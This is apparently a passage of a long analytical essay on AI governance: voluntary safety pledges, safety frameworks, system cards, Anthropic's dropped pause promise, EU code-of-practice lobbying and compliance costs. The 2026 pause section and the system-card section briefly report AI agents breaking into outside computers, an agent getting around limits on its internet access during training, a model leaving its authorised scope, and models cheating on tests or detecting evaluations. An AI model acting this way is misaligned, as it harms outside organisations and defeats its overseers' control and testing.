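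Scoring a point is also weak evidence of good conduct. Meta received one for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organisations, although end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some child exploitation. Companies that made no audio or image models automatically satisfied most of the commitment on marking AI-generated content, which helped raise the average score for that commitment to 92 percent.

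The scores also cannot show that the pledges caused any of this conduct. Wang and colleagues measured the companies only once, after they had signed, and did not compare them with companies that hadn't. OpenAI was already using outside testers before it made any promise to the White House. The seven companies that signed first scored 69 percent on average and the eight that signed two months later scored 45 percent, but the first group had probably signed early because its business practices already matched the pledges. To estimate the effect of the pledges, researchers would need scores from before July 2023 and scores for similar companies that never signed.

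### Safety frameworks and the Seoul deadline

The Seoul promise to publish a safety framework is easier to check, because anyone can see whether the document exists. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) report in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* that eight of the twenty signatories had not published one by December 2025, ten months after the deadline. The eight are all three Chinese signatories (Zhipu AI, MiniMax and 01.AI), Inflection AI, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, IBM and Samsung Electronics.

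This fits poorly with the calculation above, because publishing a document takes little effort and a missing one is easy to notice. The most likely explanation is that few people were watching these companies. Journalists and researchers scrutinise OpenAI and Google, but hardly anyone criticised Samsung. Seventeen Chinese companies also signed a separate set of domestic safety commitments in December 2024, which included testing models before release. Publishing is also less customary in China. Zhang and colleagues cite a survey by the consultancy Concordia AI in which only three of thirteen Chinese developers had published results of risk evaluations. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and cyberattack skills without releasing the results.

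The twelve companies that did publish a framework promised less than the documents' length might suggest. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the frameworks against 65 weighted criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and who in the company is responsible. These four dimensions count equally.

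| Dimension | Median score | Score from combining the best practices |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance within the company | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

The last column shows what a company would score if it copied the best existing practice on every criterion. Companies could evidently promise much more without inventing new practices, particularly in governance. For example, seven of the twelve frameworks give internal auditors no role, though internal auditors are routine in banking.

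The two studies rank the companies that appear in both similarly:

| Company | White House pledges | Safety framework |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% |
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% |
| Google | 77% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% |
| Amazon | 67% | 18% |
| Meta | 67% | 21% |
| Nvidia | 50% | 16% |
| Cohere | 43% | 8% |

The two columns use different scales, so the lower framework scores don't mean companies got worse. Stelling and colleagues deliberately chose a standard that no AI company was likely to meet yet. They scored only what the frameworks say, so a company with careful staff but a short document scores poorly. They disclose that their organisation, SaferAI, helped write G42's framework, which came third with 24 percent. The remaining three companies, xAI, Magic and Naver, scored 16, 11 and 10 percent.

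Their most useful evidence for the sceptical view is that two frameworks changed during their study. In February 2025 xAI published a draft with specific capability thresholds. It released Grok 4 in July, and in August it published a final version without those thresholds. By then Grok 4 had exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattack skills. The final version also often used "may" where the draft had used "would". Google DeepMind replaced some precise thresholds with looser ones and allowed itself to justify a release by comparing its risks with those of competitors' models, a practice that the Frontier Model Forum warned could lead to risk creep. Neither company explained the changes, so outsiders can't tell whether they had learned something or wanted more freedom.

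The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which academics compile from what companies disclose, fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, according to Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026). Part of the fall may come from new criteria and from companies that the index had not covered before, such as xAI, which scored 14. IBM scored 95 even though it had missed the Seoul deadline for publishing a document it had promised, so a high score does not show that a company kept its Seoul commitment.

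In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published grades that seven experts had given to nine companies. *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (Krishan, 2026) reports that Anthropic came first and led in five of six domains, but that the experts also criticised its "questionable military engagements". Krishan adds that the industry as a whole had been reversing its bans on military use. OpenAI removed a general ban on "military and warfare" uses from its policies in January 2024, and Google dropped a 2018 pledge not to build AI for weapons in February 2025. The bans had cost both companies little revenue while armed forces were buying little from them, and both dropped the bans as defence contracts became more attractive, as Downs and his colleagues would expect.

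### System cards: lapses, criticism and law

The norm with the best record of compliance is probably publishing a system card, a document that describes what a new model can do, how the developer tested it for dangers, and what the tests found. The system card grew out of the model card, a shorter format that Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2019. OpenAI released a long system card with GPT-4 in March 2023. Other leading developers published similar documents, and the White House pledges included a promise to publish such reports for all significant new releases.

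In 2025 several companies fell short of the norm. OpenAI launched its research agent, deep research, at the start of February and published the system card more than three weeks later. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March without a card, and a product manager told TechCrunch that the release was experimental. Google published a short card in mid-April, but critics complained that it came late and left out most of the safety results. In August, sixty British parliamentarians signed a letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments, which the company denied. By then Google had published a fuller technical report.

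OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card and said the model didn't need one because it was not a frontier model. A month later the company opened a web page with safety results for its models, including GPT-4.1. In July xAI released Grok 4 without a card, although it had promised in its draft framework to share evaluation results. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticised the release, which Samuel Marks of Anthropic called reckless. xAI published a card about six weeks after the release.

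These lapses are evidence for the norm as well as against it. When Google called its release experimental and OpenAI said that GPT-4.1 wasn't a frontier model, both accepted that a major release needs a card and argued that theirs was an exception. Finnemore and Sikkink look for this sort of justification. xAI gave no comparable reason, but it eventually published a card. A card takes little work for a company that has already run the tests, and rivals notice its absence within days. Another, less flattering explanation for why the companies caught up is that a late card no longer delays the release.

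California has since turned much of the practice into law. Since January 2026, a large developer must publish a report by the time it releases a new frontier model. The report must summarize the developer's assessment of catastrophic risks and what outside evaluators did. A release like Grok 4's would now probably be illegal there. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million. New York's law has nearly identical text, Zhang and colleagues note, but allows fines of up to $3 million for repeated violations. Under the European code of practice, companies send a similar report to the EU's AI Office but don't have to publish all of it.

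OpenAI was still publishing system cards in November 2026, when Zvi's *AI #195* mentioned one for its new models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol. The value of these cards is harder to judge. Most public data on model safety comes from the developers' own tests, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, which describes an attempt by the start-up Gray Swan to collect independent results. Gray Swan measured how often models cheat to get a good score without doing the task, and found rates from 0.8 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. According to Rost, recent models can also sometimes detect a test and behave differently during it. Even an accurate report of a developer's tests could therefore mislead readers about how the model behaves in use.

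### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

The promise to stop is a much harder test, because a developer that keeps it may lose its lead. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Anthropic's 2023 policy, in which the company wrote that its safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures fell behind.

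The policy did affect Anthropic's conduct. In May 2025 the company couldn't rule out that Claude Opus 4 might help people with basic technical knowledge make biological or chemical weapons, so it released the model with its third level of safeguards, ASL-3. These included automated filters that block dangerous requests and answers, and stronger protection for the model's weights. Anthropic (2026) says the policy pushed it to build these filters, and that it could do so at reasonable cost. But the promise had not yet required the company to stop.

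Anthropic removed it on 24 February 2026, when it published the third version of the policy. It gave three reasons:

- The thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, which meant that it could no longer show that the risk was low. But the tests didn't show that the risk was high, and longer laboratory studies ended only after more powerful models had come out.
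- Governments had done less than it had hoped, and American politics had turned against regulation.
- One company couldn't meet the highest requirements alone. Anthropic cites a RAND report, according to which protecting a model against the most capable states is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said in a TIME interview quoted by Futurism that it made little sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that incentives were also a problem, because a company that must adopt very expensive safeguards once it declares a threshold crossed has a reason not to declare it.

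The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Existing safeguards stay in the first group, but protection against theft by states, previously required for more capable models, moved to the second. In exchange, Anthropic promised a public list of safety goals, which it does not regard as binding, and a report on the overall risk from its models every three to six months. The policy requires outside expert review of these reports only in narrow circumstances. Anthropic also promised to try to match a competitor's safeguards if they are more effective and cost about the same.

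People disagreed about how far Anthropic had broken its commitments. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026), who led the work on the new version, wrote that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had said it might do so if other developers weren't making similar commitments. Williams and Freund confirm that the policy had an escape clause. In 2023 it covered only an extreme emergency, but a footnote in the second version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach a threshold without equivalent safeguards. A commenter on Karnofsky's post replied that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy was a binding commitment.

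Zvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some outsiders concluded that safety commitments from any AI company were now worthless. Zhang and colleagues quote METR's policy director, who worried about a "frog-boiling effect", in which risk rises gradually and no single step triggers a response. Williams and Freund fear that other companies will weaken their own promises and skip the new reports. They also point out that if no company can slow down alone, Anthropic ought to lobby harder for regulation. They eventually accepted the change, partly because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause.

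Anthropic's reversal is the best single piece of evidence for the sceptical view. The company was the first to make the commitment and had staked more of its reputation on it than any rival, yet dropped it before reaching the levels at which it would have become very burdensome. Its reasons were almost exactly those a sceptic would have predicted. However, it rewrote the promise in public and defended the change at length, which it would not have done if it thought nobody cared.

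### The pauses of July to September 2026

Within six months Anthropic paused anyway. So did OpenAI, and both did so after their models had broken into other organisations' computers.

OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its own agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, earlier that month. On 7 August it said it couldn't rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the "critical" level of cyber ability in its safety framework. It stopped internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter controls, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*. For two weeks it also halted some reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. Its largest planned training run of this kind stayed on hold until 28 August, according to OpenAI's own account, *Path to Astra*.

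Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured security tests. In a post at the end of August, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

On 20 September an OpenAI agent got around limits on its internet access during training and consulted an outside chatbot. The company stopped that training run and said it would pause other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. The Associated Press linked the same pause to agents that had probed American government websites over the summer. A few days later the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had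 planned to release in October, because in internal tests the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope.

Incidents best explain the timing of the pauses. Each pause followed a break-in or an escape, and no company is known to have stopped training in this period just because a test result crossed a threshold. Anthropic had already withdrawn its old pledge when it paused, so the pledge can't have been the reason.

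Norms probably influenced what the companies did next. Once a model reaches the critical level, OpenAI's framework calls for safeguards during development as well as before release. The restrictions on Astra in August fit that rule fairly well. OpenAI still released Astra in September, but reserved its most dangerous cyber abilities for a small group of testers. The companies also disclosed the incidents and explained their pauses in public, which suggests they thought outsiders were entitled to an account.

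The effect of legal exposure is hard to separate from that of the incidents, because breaking into someone's computer can lead to lawsuits and prosecution regardless of any safety framework. The Federal Trade Commission was also investigating. California's fines for breaking a framework are small for companies of this size, and the law was largely untested. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI denied it and said the relevant wording was ambiguous. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) describes a lawsuit that eight state attorneys general brought against OpenAI in October, but that suit concerns harm to minors and came too late to explain the pauses. A company preparing to sell shares has another reason for caution, since investors can sue if it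 hides a serious risk. Anthropic's shares went on sale on 19 November.

Commercial sense alone may explain why GPT-6.1 Astra was shelved, since businesses won't pay for an agent that ignores its instructions. The case would be better evidence for a norm if the model had been commercially viable but had failed a test for a danger that customers didn't care about.

None of the pauses seems to have reduced a company's lead by much. They lasted weeks, the two companies' pauses overlapped in August, and OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra by mid-November. Companies will evidently stop briefly after something has gone wrong. But no frontier developer has yet done what Anthropic once promised, which was to stop before anything had gone wrong, for as long as necessary.

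### Which norms have held

| Norm | Cost to the company | Can outsiders check? | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing a system card | Low | Yes | Lapses in 2025, later largely repaired; now law in California |
| Publishing a safety framework | Low | Yes | 12 of 20 companies by December 2025 |
| Protecting model weights | High | Hardly | Unknown for most companies |
| Refusing military work | High once armed forces want to buy | Partly | OpenAI and Google dropped their bans |
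| Pausing until safeguards are adequate | Potentially very high | Partly | Anthropic dropped its pledge; short pauses after incidents |

Norms that are easy to follow have held better than demanding ones, as the sceptics expected. Norms that are easy to check also hold better, but only if someone checks. The leading companies published their missing system cards after being criticised, while eight companies under less scrutiny ignored the Seoul deadline, largely without consequence.

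Precision can help a norm survive or make it more likely to be dropped. The rule that a card should accompany a release is precise enough for anyone to spot a breach, which probably helped it survive. xAI's framework set precise thresholds, but a model soon exceeded them and the company removed them. Vague promises last longer on paper because a company that says it "may consider" pausing can keep its word without ever pausing, so their survival is almost no evidence of how companies behave.

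The sceptics' conclusion that authorship matters little doesn't follow for norms that are easy to follow. California now legally requires system cards and safety frameworks, in roughly the form that a few companies and METR gave them. Even for the more demanding norms, Anthropic wrote the replacement for the promise it abandoned. Williams and Freund expect other developers to take that revision as a model or an excuse, much as they copied the original.

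## Whether the rule-making processes favour incumbents

Companies can copy one another's rules without any formal process, but governments and standards bodies also make rules through drafts, meetings and deadlines. These processes can favour incumbents, the states or firms that already lead when a norm is forming. Incumbents may attend meetings that others don't, supply the text and expertise that others work from, and find it easier to pay for compliance with the finished rule. Each advantage needs its own evidence, because a firm could attend every meeting without winning an argument, or gain from a rule it had no part in making if only it can afford to comply.

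### Hearing about a rule early

The most systematic evidence on access comes from product standards. Büthe and Mattli (2010), in *Standards for global markets*, studied two private bodies, ISO and IEC, which at the time produced about 80 percent of international product standards. These standards are voluntary, but World Trade Organization rules require governments to base their own regulations on them where possible.

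In both bodies, committees settle a standard's scope first and its details later, and rarely reopen a finished stage. A firm that learns about a standard late can therefore change little. Most European countries have a single national standards body, which passes information to firms and forms a common position. In the United States, hundreds of standards organisations compete with one another and share what they know only with their own members. Büthe and Mattli expected this fragmentation to put American firms at a disadvantage.

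They tested the idea in 2001 and 2002 by surveying standards managers at firms in the United States, Germany, Spain, Sweden and Britain. The firms came from five industries: chemicals, rubber and plastics, medical devices, petroleum products, and iron and steel. The survey received 1,385 responses, a rate of 32 percent.

| | American firms | European firms |
|---|---|---|
| Usually hear of a new standard at the planning stage | Under 7% | Over 11% |
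| Know of it by the public enquiry, the last chance to change it | Under 70% | 83% |
| Ask their national standards body for help sometimes or often | 13% | 38% |
| How often first proposals differ from the firm's own practice (1 = rarely, 5 = very often) | 2.42 | 2.06 |

European firms were also about seven percentage points more likely than otherwise similar American firms to be involved often. Most firms in both groups said early involvement was important when they succeeded in influencing a standard.

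These results are hard to reconcile with the view that powerful states set the norms, because the United States was at least as powerful as Europe and its firms did worse. Firms seldom asked their governments to step in. In accounting standards, by contrast, American interests tended to prevail because American institutions fitted the international body better, according to *The Privatization of Regulation in the World Economy* (2011), Büthe and Mattli's summary of *The New Global Rulers* in The Regulatory Review.

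Büthe and Mattli found that firm size had no effect on involvement once they controlled for other factors, including whether an employee had already served on a standards committee. If large firms get involved mainly because they can afford to send people to committees, controlling for committee service would hide much of the effect of size. Their survey also relied on firms' own accounts of their influence and left out developing countries.

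### The EU's code for general-purpose AI

The European Commission invited American AI companies to help with the European Union's code of practice, so they did not have to hear about it through a fragmented system at home.

EU legislators added rules for general-purpose models late in the negotiations over the AI Act and left many details open. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026), formal standard-setting was too slow to supply those details in time, so the legislators turned to a code of practice. The Commission appointed thirteen independent experts to draft it, and Euronews (2025) reported that about 1,000 participants could give feedback in plenary sessions and workshops. Drafts came out in November and December 2024 and March 2025, and the final text in July 2025.

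The Commission presents this breadth as a strength. Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, calls the code "co-designed by AI stakeholders" (IAPP, *European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI code of practice*).

Two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, described a much less equal process after interviewing insiders and reading lobby papers. According to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, companies that build models had their own workshops with the experts who chaired the drafting. Nearly half of the companies on the reported invitation list were American. About 350 other organisations could not attend, and sources said that they never received the promised minutes. In the larger meetings, participants submitted questions in advance and voted on them, but could not unmute themselves. Civil society groups got their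 own workshop only after the third draft, and one participant said officials told them then that only minor changes were still possible.

Google made the opposite complaint, telling the Commission in January 2025 that other stakeholders heavily outweighed model developers. Both complaints can be accurate, since a developer was one of hundreds of participants in a plenary but one of a few dozen in a workshop. The workshops resemble the informal channels that Stone found alongside the International Monetary Fund's formal rules, except that the AI Act itself provided for some of the inequality. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that the Act gives model providers the leading role in drawing up a code and other stakeholders a supporting one.

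The workshops are better evidence that the process favoured AI developers in general than that it favoured the leading ones, since Mistral of France and Silo AI of Finland were also on the invitation list. In June 2025, *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (Nemitz and Oueslati, 2025) made the sharper charge that the Commission was giving a few leading American companies privileged access as the drafting ended. Gardhouse and colleagues mention the same concern, but they cite this article for it and Oueslati co-wrote both pieces, so they don't independently support it.

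The campaign groups also objected to the consultancies that supported the drafting. Kroet (2025), in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*, reported that the groups were taking the matter to the European Ombudsman. One of the consultancies, Wavestone, had won a Microsoft partner award, and another belonged to Accenture, which works with several model developers. Insiders said the consultants handled meetings and communications, and reviewed or summarised written comments. Someone summarising comments could tilt the results, but the groups did not show that anyone had done so.

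### What changed between the drafts

The drafts are better evidence of influence than the meetings are. The campaign groups compared the second draft with the third, and the final text shows which changes lasted.

| Subject | Second draft | Third draft | Final code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large-scale illegal discrimination | A systemic risk that developers must assess | An optional risk to consider | Still off the mandatory list, but developers must look for further systemic risks |
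| Training data obtained from others | Check it for copyright problems | Make "reasonable efforts" to get adequate information | No separate measure |
| Output that infringes copyright | Prohibit infringing uses of the model | Make "reasonable efforts" to reduce the risk | Use proportionate technical safeguards and prohibit infringing uses |

Google and Microsoft had both asked the drafters, in identical wording, to make discrimination an optional risk, and the third draft did so. Corporate Europe Observatory concludes that the companies coordinated and that their request led to the change. The identical wording does suggest coordination, perhaps through a shared trade association, but it doesn't show that the request caused the change, because the drafters had their own reason for it. According to *EU's general purpose AI code*, an analysis by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, the drafters thought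 that a model's developer can't foresee every use, so the companies that build products on the model should be responsible for infringements of human rights.

European politics had also moved in the companies' direction. EPRS (2025), the European Parliament's research service, describes a new Commission agenda of cutting red tape and catching up with competitors. The Commission might have wanted a shorter code even if no company had asked for one. Pressure from the US government is another possible cause, but its letter opposing the code became public only in late April, after the third draft. *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) says that feedback led to "substantial changes" but does not say who gave that feedback.

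The companies didn't win everything, as the rule on infringing output became stricter again in the final version. Lawmakers also pressed for changes. Brando Benifei, who had helped negotiate the AI Act for the Parliament, said lawmakers had secured important provisions on fundamental rights and copyright, while model providers "obtained important concessions". Publishers and other rightsholders were also organised. *Lobbying intensifies on EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, from the publishers' association STM, reports that they attacked the third draft and that Spain wanted a comprehensive revision. Meanwhile, Verfassungsblog's *When Guidance Becomes Overreach* (2025) argued that the draft threatened to go beyond the Act it was meant to explain.

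### Signing, signing in part and refusing

Developers could refuse to sign a code they disliked, which gave the largest ones some leverage over the drafters. A civil society representative told the campaign groups that the code would be "a joke" if the main developers stayed out. CERRE's *AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026), a think tank paper from a project supported by Amazon and Microsoft, argues that a government can monitor a few powerful companies more easily than many small ones, but that the powerful few also bargain with it on more equal terms and can capture it more easily.

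However, the European Commission's *General FAQ* says that a developer that doesn't sign the EU code of practice must show by other means that it complies with the AI Act. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signatories could expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines.

On 1 August 2025 the Commission announced 26 signatories, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). By September 2026 its list had 21 full signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral, but no Chinese company. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, as it had said it would (Reuters, *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*, 2025), and must meet the Act's transparency and copyright rules in another way.

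Meta refused to sign the code at all. Its chief lobbyist had said during the drafting that the company wouldn't sign without significant changes. The drafters made some changes that Meta wanted, but it still didn't sign, so one of the richest companies in the process failed to get a text it could accept. Google had also suggested it might not sign, but it did. Google may have signed because its threat worked, or because it preferred the code to proving compliance alone.

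### The European standards committee

The AI Act also relies on ordinary technical standards, which are being written by JTC 21, a joint committee of two private European bodies, CEN and CENELEC. The committee mostly deals with "high-risk" uses of AI, such as in education or the justice system, so its work is only indirect evidence about frontier models. But its standards will matter a lot in law, because a company that follows one is presumed to comply with the Act.

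The two bodies don't publish the committee's membership. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025) used online searches, largely on LinkedIn, to find 143 people who said they took part.

| Affiliation | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Corporations | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Others | 29 | 20% |

This is a campaign group's count of people who advertise their role, and corporate staff may be keener to do so than others. The European Commission (2025) gave no competing figures in its reply. It agreed that industry had a majority, but said this was natural for highly technical work and that civil society was better represented than in standard-setting for other safety laws. It also said that its own officials were following the work "much more than usual", which could limit how far companies can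 shape the standards in their own favour.

More than half of the corporate members came from European companies, and nearly a quarter from American ones. The multinationals Microsoft, IBM and Huawei each had four current employees among the members. A company with branches in several countries can join several national delegations. One anonymous expert described people from seven countries who made much the same point and turned out to have the same line manager. Because the process looks for consensus among countries, one company's opinion could pass for widespread agreement.

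Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who took part in standard-setting for a long time, said that a draft often begins as an empty page with an open call for contributions, and that companies with an existing internal policy submit it. The closer the standard stays to that policy, the less the company has to change. A company can gain this advantage without a majority on the committee if its document is ready first.

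The committee's delays have also helped companies, intentionally or not. Gardhouse and colleagues write that late standards were a key reason for postponing the Act's high-risk duties to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

### Countries that are mostly absent

Poorer countries are absent from many of the forums where governments discuss frontier AI. In 2024 a UN advisory body examined seven non-UN international AI initiatives, including the OECD's principles and the Bletchley Declaration. It found that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, had joined none of them. It also found that only seven countries had joined all of them, but this is less informative because one of the initiatives was a statement by the G7, which has only seven member countries.

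African governments have had particularly little part in work on the most capable models. According to Iluobe and Selvan (2026), in *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation*, Kenya is the only African country in the international network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models. None of the twenty companies that made the Seoul commitments was African, Latin American or Indian.

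Governments may also be absent because they have other priorities. Iluobe and Selvan read 35 speeches and statements by African governments and the African Union, together with the AI strategies of thirteen countries and the Union. All the strategies strongly emphasised development. They rated attention to safety as low in six of the thirteen countries and high in only two, Nigeria and Morocco. Where governments did discuss risks, they mostly meant disinformation, privacy, bias and lost jobs, and said little about the dangers that frontier safety frameworks address. A government that thinks electricity and schools are more urgent may not send anyone to a meeting on capability thresholds, even if invited.

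But governments also have less reason to develop a position on rules they don't expect to influence, so exclusion could also cause the low priority. Iluobe and Selvan can't separate these explanations, because they studied what governments say in public and not who was invited or turned away. The consequences are similar either way. Iluobe and Selvan cite research showing that safety tests designed elsewhere don't transfer reliably to African settings, where languages and infrastructure differ. If nobody from those settings helps write the tests, a model could pass them and still be unsafe there.

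### Compliance costs and size thresholds

A fixed cost takes up a larger share of a small firm's revenue than of a large one's. Suppose that writing a safety framework, running the tests and paying the lawyers costs any developer $10 million a year. That is 0.05 percent of revenue for a developer that earns $20 billion, and 25 percent for one that earns $40 million. Relative to revenue, the rule costs the small developer 500 times as much, even if nobody intended it to.

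Legislators know this argument, and the main laws on frontier AI exempt smaller developers. The exemptions depend on computing power, measured as the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, and sometimes on revenue.

| Law | Training computation | Annual revenue | What applies above the thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than $500 million | Publishing and following a safety framework |
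| New York, RAISE Act as amended in 2026 | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than $500 million | Much the same |
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ operations | No threshold | Assessing and reducing systemic risks |

In California, the small developer in the example would not need a framework, even if it trained a model above the computing threshold. It would still have to publish basic information about the model and report serious incidents. The heaviest burden relative to revenue would fall on a developer just above the revenue threshold, which would spend about 2 percent of its revenue on compliance. That is forty times the large developer's share, but much less likely to drive a developer out of business.

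Europe offers small developers less protection. A developer with little revenue gets no exemption once it has used more than 10²⁵ operations to train a model, although the AI Act says that codes of practice should give small companies simpler ways to comply. In practice, few companies face the heaviest duties. The European Commission says in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that the safety chapter is relevant only to the small number of providers of the most advanced models. Many of the code's signatories have no such model.

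Revenue can also be a misleading measure of what a developer can afford. At 2025 prices, renting the chips for a training run of 10²⁶ operations cost very roughly $100 million. A start-up that can raise that much from investors can probably find another $10 million for compliance. Computing costs are a much larger obstacle for such a company than the cost of safety rules.

A law can strengthen large firms even if its thresholds exempt small ones. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg followed more than 27,000 websites as the EU's data protection regulation took effect in 2018. They found that, within a week, the sites used 15 percent fewer outside technology suppliers for European visitors. The sites were more likely to keep the biggest suppliers, and concentration in that market rose by 17 percent. Much of the overall effect had faded by the end of the year, though it lasted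 in advertising. Something similar could happen in AI if business customers come to demand that small developers supply the paperwork the law requires only of large ones.

Voluntary norms have no formal size threshold. Members of the Frontier Model Forum scored higher than other companies on the White House pledges, which is consistent with the cost argument, but the closer scrutiny they face could also explain the difference. Incumbents might also welcome a burden that their rivals share, which is part of how the Brussels effect is supposed to spread European rules. The best evidence that incumbents want rules to hold back competitors would be a leading developer lobbying against an exemption for small firms.

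### Separating influence from expertise

The head counts can't show who influenced a rule. Companies with frontier models have the most relevant knowledge, so a sensible drafter would listen to them even if they had no political power. If drafters remove a proposed test after a developer says it doesn't work, the developer may have used its influence or may have been right.

A better method than counting who took part is to compare what each participant asked for with what later drafts contained. Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee did this in 2006 for more than 30 American federal regulations and almost 1,700 public comments. They found that agencies tended to change their rules in the direction businesses wanted, but not in the direction other commenters wanted. However, businesses may also have sent better-informed comments, which could explain some of the difference.

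Some of the evidence needed to study this for the EU code already exists. Germany's lobby register contains *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, a submission on the second draft objecting to "overly prescriptive, unnecessary and possibly dangerous rules". A researcher could collect such papers from every side and list each request, including those that failed. Specialists with no stake in the outcome could then judge whether each request had technical merit, without knowing who had made it.

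If developers succeeded mainly with requests that the specialists thought sound, expertise would better explain their success. If they also succeeded with requests that the specialists rejected, while other participants failed with equally weak ones, that would point to influence. Comparing large and small developers matters as much, because Google and a start-up may ask for the same change with equally good reasons. If the drafters agreed more often when Google asked, the process would have favoured an incumbent and not just the AI industry.

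## How long early advantage has lasted in other international institutions

Older international institutions give clearer evidence of whether early privileges outlast the lead that produced them, because their founders have had decades to fall behind. The record is mixed. Britain and France still hold nuclear and financial privileges from a time when they were far more powerful than most other countries. But the United States lost its guaranteed majority in the first global satellite organisation after nine years, while it still led the West in satellites.

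### Why early choices are hard to reverse

In a path-dependent process, early choices make later alternatives harder to adopt or less likely. *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (Pierson, 2000) illustrates this with an urn that holds one red and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, returns it with another ball of the same colour, and repeats this many times. The first draw moves the red share from 1/2 to either 2/3 or 1/3. The urn holds 101 balls before the hundredth draw, so that draw moves the red share by less than one percentage point.

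If the first ball drawn is red, red has a three in four chance of holding the majority in the long run. If the first two are red, the chance is seven in eight. Before the first draw, every final share from 0 to 100 percent is equally likely, so nobody could predict which colour would hold the majority.

Pierson took four causes of this pattern from the economist Brian Arthur, who studied how one technology beats another, and argued that they also operate in politics:

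- Set-up costs: founding an organisation takes years of negotiation, and members who have paid for one are reluctant to pay for a second.
- Learning: officials become skilled at using the existing procedures, and much of that skill would be useless elsewhere.
- Coordination: each member gets more out of an arrangement as others join it.
- Adaptive expectations: people back the arrangement they expect to win, which helps it to win.

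The urn model leaves out power. In the urn, an early lead arises by chance and nobody can change the rule for adding balls, whereas the founders of an international institution usually lead because they are strong, and they write the rules. Pierson points out that people with authority can use it to get more, so a small early difference in power can grow. They also deliberately make their rules hard to change, because they expect rivals to take over one day. Politicians who might reform an institution have little reason to do so if the benefits will arrive after they have left office. For example, Ronald Reagan's budget director saw the long-term finances of American pensions as "some other guy's problem", so he declined to work on them.

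Economists have objected that bad choices don't last if someone can profit from correcting them. Pierson replies that this may be true of products but not of institutions, since nobody can patent a better voting rule and sell it. Page (2006) complained in *Path Dependence* that the term had come to cover almost any process in which someone claims to find increasing returns. The complaint partly applies here, because an old rule can survive for different reasons. If members keep a rule because it is hard to replace, an alternative that is easy to adopt should displace it. If one member is blocking a change that the rest want, an alternative helps only if they can use it without that member.

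### Why a leader might accept limits

A state with a temporary lead can also decide how to use it. *After Victory* (Ikenberry, 2000) studies the settlements that followed major wars, including those of 1815, 1919 and 1945. The winner of a war can dominate the other states, withdraw, or build institutions that last. Weaker states, which fear both domination and abandonment, accept these institutions because the rules restrain the winner too. In effect, the winner gives up some freedom while it is strong in exchange for rules that will still suit it when it is weaker.

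Ikenberry expects this bargain to work best when the gap in power is very large and the states are democracies, which can bind themselves more credibly. Both conditions held among the Western countries after 1945, and the order they built outlived the Cold War. Ikenberry also admits that the bargain is puzzling, because weaker states that expect the leader to decline might do better to wait for a better deal.

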